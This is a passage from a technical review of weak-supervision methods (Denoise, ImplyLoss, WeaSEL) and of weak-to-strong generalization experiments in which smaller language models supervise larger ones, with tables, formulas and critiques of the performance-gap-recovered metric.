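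The random rules are unusually easy to reject because the text doesn't predict their votes, whereas it fully determines the votes of a real keyword rule, even the wrong ones. A third test comes closer to this situation by using a rule that votes positive if a film review contains "excellent" and negative otherwise. WeaSEL kept its original F1 with ten copies of the rule, while the label models quickly got worse. Rühling Cachay and colleagues call the rule adversarial, but it is probably slightly better than chance. If "excellent" appears in 10% of reviews and 80% of those are positive, the rule is right 56% of the time. The test mostly shows that WeaSEL resists repeated votes, not that it can reject a mistake that most of the rules share.

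### Denoise

*Denoising Multi-Source Weak Supervision for Neural Text Classification* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2020) presents an earlier joint model, now usually called Denoise, that also trains without clean labels. It starts from majority votes, and one network learns how reliable each rule is while a classifier trains on the reweighted votes. Unlike WeaSEL, Denoise also uses examples that no rule covers. It trains the classifier to keep its predictions on these examples close to an average of its earlier predictions.

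Ren and colleagues illustrate the reweighting with a review of a restaurant where the service was friendly but the meal was awful. Two rules vote positive because of the words "pleased" and "friendly", and one votes negative because of "awful". The network gives each positive vote a weight of 0.107 and the negative vote a weight of 0.248, so the combined label is negative, which is correct.

According to the published formulas, Denoise is less of a joint model than it appears. The network scores each rule using only the text and the rule's vote, so it can't distinguish between two rules that cast the same vote on the same review. The two positive rules therefore get identical weights. To create the classifier's training labels, Denoise averages each rule's weights over all covered texts, so two texts with the same votes get the same label. The classifier's predictions don't affect those labels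 either.

### ImplyLoss

ImplyLoss, a method by Awasthi and colleagues, needs clean labels for training. People label an example and then generalize it into a rule, so each rule comes with at least one example that it labels correctly. For a question classification task, writing 68 such rules took 90 minutes, and the rules covered 4,637 unlabeled questions.

One network estimates the probability $r$ that a rule is right on a particular example, and another estimates the probability $p$ of the label that the rule assigns. On unlabeled examples, the loss is

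$$-\log\big(1 - r\,(1-p)\big).$$

If $r$ is 0.9 and $p$ is 0.1, the loss is 1.66. Lowering $r$ to 0.1 reduces the loss to 0.09 and effectively removes the rule's vote from training. The networks could reduce this loss to zero by removing every vote, but the clean labels prevent this because they show where each rule is right.

ImplyLoss beat training on the clean labels alone by 0.8 to 11.7 points on five tasks. Its lead over training on the clean labels plus Snorkel's labels was 12.4 points on the question task but less than 1 point on the other four. Linking rules to specific examples seems to matter less than having clean labels, since removing the link changed the scores by no more than 0.7 points. When Ren and colleagues tested ImplyLoss without the clean data it requires, it reached 93.6% accuracy on YouTube comments but only 51.1% on film reviews.

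### Better labels or a better end model

An end model can be more accurate than its labels only if it disagrees with them. WeaSEL's training reduces that disagreement, so when the end model corrects a label, the label shifts toward the correction and the end model loses its advantage on that example. Joint training could therefore make both networks more accurate while narrowing the accuracy gap between them. Measuring this would require comparing both with a fixed baseline, such as majority vote. Rühling Cachay and colleagues report only end-model scores, so their results can't show whether the gap grew or shrank.

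Ren and colleagues provide more evidence from two tests, both scored by accuracy. In one, they trained a separate classifier of the same kind on Denoise's improved labels. In the other, they combined majority votes with Denoise's self-training.

| Dataset | Majority votes | Denoise's labels, separate classifier | Majority votes with self-training | Full Denoise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 77.0 | 89.8 | 89.3 | 94.9 |
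| IMDb | 72.5 | 80.2 | 81.4 | 82.9 |
| Yelp | 81.5 | 85.8 | 82.9 | 87.5 |
| AGNews | 75.8 | 84.3 | 81.3 | 85.7 |
| Spouse | 70.7 | 78.0 | 79.7 | 81.3 |

Full Denoise gains 11 points on average over majority votes. The improved labels alone add about 8 points, and self-training alone adds about 7. These gains overlap, but either one gives a two-stage pipeline most of the benefit. The full system also uses the rules when it classifies a test example, so its last few points don't all come from the end model.

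ImplyLoss also makes the labels much more accurate. On the question task, the rules were right 64% of the time before training, and the votes ImplyLoss kept were right 98% of the time. The final classifier was right on about 85% of all questions. These figures cover different sets of questions, but they suggest that most of the improvement was in the labels.

### Independent comparisons

In WRENCH, Zhang and colleagues tested Denoise on 14 classification datasets, and it was among the three best methods on only one, a video task. It scored 91.3 there, compared with 90.6 for logistic regression trained on majority votes. On the text tasks, Denoise was at a disadvantage because its small classifier uses fixed BERT features, while the best two-stage methods fine-tune a whole language model. But it also missed the top three on the other three non-text datasets, where the two-stage methods used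 small models too. The comparison doesn't include WeaSEL, and it leaves out ImplyLoss because that method uses clean labels in training.

Zhang and colleagues also tested ConNet, a joint model for tagging text. Its F1, averaged over eight datasets, was about 2 points lower than that of BERT trained on majority votes. With an LSTM in place of BERT, the gap was about 4 points.

CHMM, the best label model on those tagging tasks, avoids the main objection to two-stage training because it reads the text, but it is still trained separately from the end model. Its labels scored about 2 points higher than majority vote on average, but BERT trained on them scored less than 1 point higher than BERT trained on majority votes. BERT could apparently make some of the same corrections by itself.

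Newer work has also kept the stages separate. *Stronger Than You Think* evaluates pipelines that combine the votes before training the end model. *Weak Supervision for Improved Precision in Search Systems* (2025) does the same, but uses a small set of clean labels to learn how much to trust each rule. It then uses the result to refine the search system's existing labels.

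## Comparison with language models supervised by weaker models

An end model usually learns from labelers much simpler than itself, as does a large language model trained on a smaller one's labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this arrangement at OpenAI because people may one day have to supervise AI systems whose work they can't reliably check. In their experiments, a small language model stands in for the human supervisor and a larger one for the AI system.

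### Performance gap recovered

Each experiment has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on clean labels. This model is the weak supervisor.
2. Label new examples with the weak supervisor, and fine-tune a larger pretrained model, the student, on those labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on clean labels. Its performance is the strong ceiling, an estimate of the best the student could do.

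With $P$ for accuracy or another test score, performance gap recovered (PGR) is

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{P_{\text{student}} - P_{\text{weak}}}{P_{\text{ceiling}} - P_{\text{weak}}} .$$

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor and 1 if it matches its ceiling, the accuracy it reaches when trained on clean labels. In one experiment, the supervisor was AlexNet, an older image classifier with 56.6% accuracy. A student built on DINO, a newer network pretrained without labels, reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on clean ones, so its PGR was 7.6/18.3, or 42%. A smaller DINO student had a higher PGR, 58%, even though it was less accurate at 60.7%, because its ceiling was only 63.7%.

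The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, whose pretraining compute differed by up to seven orders of magnitude. Students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every setting, though the margin varied widely.

| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | Change that helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 text classification datasets | Above 20% even for very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confident predictions |
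| Choosing the best move in chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some small gaps | Passing labels through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT response people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | First training the student to generate the responses |

The confidence reward applies even when the student's prediction contradicts the weak label. It raised median PGR on the text datasets from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, but it made small students slightly worse.

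Performance gap recovered (PGR) works less well as a measure when the supervision comes from labeling functions. Calculated from the WRENCH scores for MeTaL and BERT, PGR is 74% on Yelp and 12% on TREC. On CDR it would be 307%, because the student and the ceiling both scored below the label model, which makes the numerator and denominator of the ratio negative. The Yelp figure also includes BERT's gains on reviews that the labeling functions left unlabeled.

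PGR can also credit weak labels for what the student could do before training. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) used a small language model, OLMo2-1B, to label multiple-choice questions for the larger OLMo2-13B. The teacher scored 43.1%. The student scored 73.8% before training, 74.7% after training on a random selection of weak labels, and 81.2% after training on clean labels. The student trained on weak labels had a PGR of 83%, but the untrained student already had a PGR of 81%. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure recovery from the untrained student's score, which gives 12%.

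The same problem may affect some of the 2023 results. Burns and colleagues found that prompting their largest models with five clean examples was competitive with fine-tuning on many text tasks, so weak labels may have added little to what those models could already do.

### Where the two settings differ

| | Labeling functions | Weaker language model | Does evidence from rules carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
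| Errors | Fixed, often linked to a word | Fixed, linked to the model's limited ability | Yes, on the danger of errors that are easy to learn |
| Abstention | Common | Absent unless someone filters the labels | Mostly for label correction, less for coverage expansion |
| Number of supervisors | Usually several | Usually one | Only where several models label the same examples |
| Readability | People can read the rule | People see predictions and internal activations | Very little |
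| Student's pretraining | Optional | Extensive | Yes, on the value of a good representation |
| Clean labels | Help people write rules and tune the student | Train the supervisor and evaluate the student | Yes, on the difficulty of deciding when to stop |

### Errors that the student can predict

Like a rule, a language model with fixed parameters makes the same mistake whenever it gets the same example. Burns and colleagues tested how much this matters while holding label accuracy constant. They trained weak supervisors on part of a GPT-4-family model's numerical representation of science questions, and trained students on all of it. The students could imitate these supervisors and improved on them very little. When Burns and colleagues instead flipped clean labels at random until they were as inaccurate as the supervisors' labels, the students became much more accurate than the labels they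 were trained on.

In a more extreme test, they added the weak supervisor's answer to every prompt. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, because the student could reproduce its training labels by copying that answer. A keyword reveals a rule's vote in the same way, so the evidence from rules applies well to this case.

The two settings may differ in how easy the errors are to learn. On the text datasets, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones, despite their greater capacity. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller models when fine-tuning data is limited. But students learned the errors much faster when the errors followed a simple pattern, in which the longest questions were the ones mislabeled.

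Some explanations seem to apply in both settings. Shin and colleagues tested overlap density with pairs of pretrained models and with label models, and in both cases the student improved more when the estimated overlap was higher.

### Abstentions and learned trust

A weak supervisor normally labels every example, so a model outperforms it by correcting its labels. The nearest counterpart to coverage expansion is training only on easy examples and testing on hard ones, which Burns and colleagues did with chess puzzles, using correct moves as labels. Their models improved on puzzles somewhat harder than those in training, but on the hardest puzzles they did about as well as untrained models or slightly worse. An end model trained with rules that cover only obvious spam could have the same problem, though the chess results are weak evidence of how well it would handle less obvious spam.

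Trust functions create abstentions by discarding doubtful labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues first run the teacher on problems with known answers, then train a small network to predict from the teacher's internal activations whether the teacher's answer is right. They apply this network to unlabeled problems and train the student only on the most trusted answers. In the OLMo2 example, this raised the student's score to 80.9%, close to the 81.2% from clean labels.

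The table shows results on harder tasks, with the same number of training examples for each method within a row.

| Task, teacher and student | Teacher | Untrained student | Random weak labels | Trusted weak labels | Clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition math, Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-8B | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess, Qwen3-0.6B to Qwen3-14B | 6.9 | 0.0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
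| Chess, OLMo2-1B to OLMo2-13B | 28.5 | 0.0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

In the second row, the student trained on trusted labels scored higher than the one trained on clean labels, mostly because the two trained on different puzzles and the trust function favored easier ones. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the same puzzles but replaced the 5% of labels marked wrong with the official answers, the score fell only from 44.1 to 43.6. OLMo2 remained well short of its clean-label score, so the method doesn't always close the gap.

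Trust functions also partly make up for the teacher's opacity. Anyone who reads the "check out" rule can guess which harmless comments it will mislabel, but a neural network has no such text to read. The trust functions separated right answers from wrong ones with AUCs of 0.83 to 0.92, but they don't explain the errors, and they worked less well when the question format changed, for instance from multiple choice to chess. Experience with reading and editing rules is therefore of little use with neural teachers.

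### Agreement among several models

Most research on label models doesn't apply when there is only one supervisor, because there is no agreement between supervisors to estimate accuracy from. It becomes relevant when several models label the same examples. In *DC-W2S*, Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) combined such labels to train a process reward model, which scores each step of a written chain of reasoning, in this case about whether reducing one gene's activity affects another gene.

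Chan and colleagues call their labelers labeling functions. Some are prompts that ask a Qwen3-32B model to judge a step. Others have a smaller model continue the reasoning several times and count the step as correct if enough of the continuations reach the right answer. A majority vote determines the label used to train the student, a Qwen3-4B model.

Chan and colleagues tested the student by having it choose the best of eight reasoning attempts. The chosen answers had an average F1 of 68.5 across four cell types, compared with 66.9 for a student trained on a single labeler. They also selected training data by how much the labelers agreed on each step and on similar steps. On a cell type left out of training, a student trained on 100,000 selected attempts had an F1 of about 64.5, compared with 64.0 for one trained on the full set of 351,000.

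These gains suggest that agreement among labelers is useful, but this isn't a clear example of weak supervision because the labelers had access to the correct final answer and the 32B judge is larger than the student. The F1 scores measure final answers, so they don't show whether the student was more accurate than the majority vote on individual steps. Several labelers are also the same model with different prompts, so their agreement may reflect a shared mistake, as with near-duplicate rules.

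### What pretraining contributes

Pretraining made a large difference on the film reviews, and *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect within single language models. The students were 154 checkpoints (saved versions) from the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B and 317 from that of OLMo-7B. Models of about 1 billion parameters supplied the weak labels. The task was to predict which of two responses people or an AI system had judged more helpful or harmless.

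Students built on early checkpoints, such as Pythia's first 15, failed to beat their supervisor. Later ones succeeded, and their accuracy eventually leveled off. Student accuracy also correlated with how well a linear classifier could extract the relevant concepts from the checkpoint ($R^2 \approx 0.90$ for Pythia on harmlessness). This correlation is partly to be expected, because each student was itself a linear classifier on a frozen checkpoint.

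Yao and colleagues also analyze a simplified case in which the true label depends on one direction $v_*$ in a space with $d$ dimensions. Pretraining finds the direction in which unlabeled inputs vary most. If this is close enough to $v_*$, the student's direction $w_T$ after $T$ training steps satisfies, for large $d$,

$$E\lVert w_T-v_*\rVert^2 \leq r^T D_0 + (1-r^T)D_\infty, \qquad D_\infty = \frac{7\delta G}{\mu}+\frac{2\phi^2}{\mu^2},$$

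apart from a term that vanishes as $d$ grows. $D_0$ is the starting bound, and $r$ is slightly below 1, so the bound moves toward $D_\infty$. The first part of $D_\infty$ comes from noise in training, with $\delta$ setting the step size and $G$ the size of the noise. The second grows with $\phi$, which limits the weak supervisor's bias. $\mu$ measures how strongly training pulls the student toward the truth. A student that starts in a random direction makes almost no progress in this model, even with clean labels.

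The bound applies to the student's distance from the truth and doesn't compare that distance with the supervisor's. In the simulations, well-pretrained students did outperform the supervisor, but long training made them reproduce more of its errors.

Some students can outperform their teachers without pretraining, though. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies a teacher and student that are both linear models with $p$ weights. The student sees $m$ examples labeled by the teacher. If $m \geq p$, it copies the teacher exactly. If $m < p$, many sets of weights fit the labels and training selects the smallest weights, so the student keeps only part of both the teacher's signal and its error.

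Suppose the true weights are $\beta$, the teacher's are $\beta+e$, and inputs vary equally in all directions. The student's expected squared error is then

$$\left(1-\frac{m}{p}\right)\lVert\beta\rVert^2+\frac{m}{p}\lVert e\rVert^2 .$$

The student's error here is a weighted average of the error from always predicting zero and the teacher's error, so the student can beat the teacher only if the teacher is worse than predicting zero. Zeinalpour and Najafi show that useful gains are possible when inputs vary much more in some directions than others. With a limited sample, the student can then learn more signal than error, but too many examples can restore the error. They cite a 2025 study by Busbridge and colleagues that found a similar pattern in language models, where adding teacher-labeled examples eventually removed the student's advantage.

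This is a reason to vary the number of weak labels in experiments with labeling functions instead of assuming that more is better. The exact thresholds don't apply there, since they depend on linear models and on how the inputs vary.

### Deciding when to stop

Language models trained on a weaker model's labels also learn its errors if training goes on too long, sometimes before they have seen every example once. On the text datasets, stopping at the best point according to clean labels raised PGR by 15 points over training to the end and by 10 points over stopping according to weak labels. The dispute over clean validation data in weak supervision therefore applies here too, although weak labels seem to give some useful guidance. Burns and colleagues treat the clean-label result as a diagnostic, not as a valid method. They checked results against clean labels many times while developing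 their methods, but held out GPT-4 and about half of the text datasets from this process.

Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, calculate how much stopping early can help in a simple network. Its first layer is random, and only the output weights change in training. The teacher has a limited number of neurons, while the student has infinitely many and starts with all its output weights at zero. If the target function has an average squared size of 1, and $L_T$ and $L_S$ are the teacher's and student's squared errors, then

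$$L_S \geq L_T^2 .$$

For certain targets, stopping the student's training at the right time brings its error $L_S$ down to the order of $L_T^2$, where $L_T$ is the teacher's error. A teacher error of 0.01 could give a student error on the order of 0.0001. With unlimited training, the student's error returns to 0.01.

The right stopping time depends on the teacher's error and the complexity of the true function, which are hard to know without clean labels. Targets that mix simple and complex parts may also need a different stopping time for each part. The results assume that certain random quantities behave like Gaussian ones, which simulations support. They also assume that the teacher's errors come only from its limited size. A misleading keyword in a labeling rule causes a different kind of error, which a student may learn early, so early stopping could help less with rules.

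### Labeling functions as an experimental analogue

Rules take little effort to write and little compute to run, so researchers could use them to study when a student copies its supervisor. Such studies would be informative about stronger AI systems if researchers could control the rules' errors and check the answers, and if the errors were realistic and about as easy to imitate as a real supervisor's.

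The best argument for using rules is that researchers can control them. They can read a rule, predict its mistakes, and change its keyword or coverage. They can also delete the keyword from the student's input while keeping every training label the same, which would separate the effect of label accuracy from the effect of being able to detect what triggered the label. Randomly flipping labels also offers control, but a rule can produce errors that a person might make, such as labeling a postponed wedding as a marriage.

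With clean labels for covered examples, researchers can also count, for each rule and each group of examples, how many wrong labels the student corrects and how many right ones it replaces with wrong ones, whereas PGR combines everything into one number. The 2023 experiments, which used small language models as supervisors, also had clean labels, so this is an advantage only over studying human supervisors.

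Keyword rules don't easily reproduce the errors of a capable supervisor. The two-word rule mislabels "an incredible burden", which almost any reader would recognize as criticism. A capable supervisor is more likely to fail on examples that are difficult for it, and it may fail on similar examples for the same reason. A student would then see fewer similar examples with correct labels, so experiments with keyword rules could overstate how often students correct a capable supervisor. Prompted language models are probably a better substitute for such a supervisor, but their errors are harder to inspect.

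How easily a student imitates a labeler depends on both of them. The word-count model copied the two-word rule perfectly, but the SentenceBERT model didn't. Burns and colleagues warn that future models could be very good at predicting what people will say, including their mistakes. Such a model might imitate a human supervisor more easily than SentenceBERT can imitate a keyword rule. Keyword rules can still be useful for studying that danger if the student can easily detect the keywords. Researchers should measure how well the student predicts the supervisor's errors on new examples before comparing results across settings.

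When people supervise work beyond human ability, they may be unable to check the answers. Without a trusted answer, they can't calculate PGR or tell a correction from a new mistake. More unlabeled data may not help, because two different truths can produce identical weak labels, as in Li and Cai's example. One could train a trust function on easier problems with known answers and apply it to harder ones, as Uzunoğlu and colleagues did for math. In their test, 69% of the answers it selected were correct, but they could calculate this only because the harder problems also had known answers.
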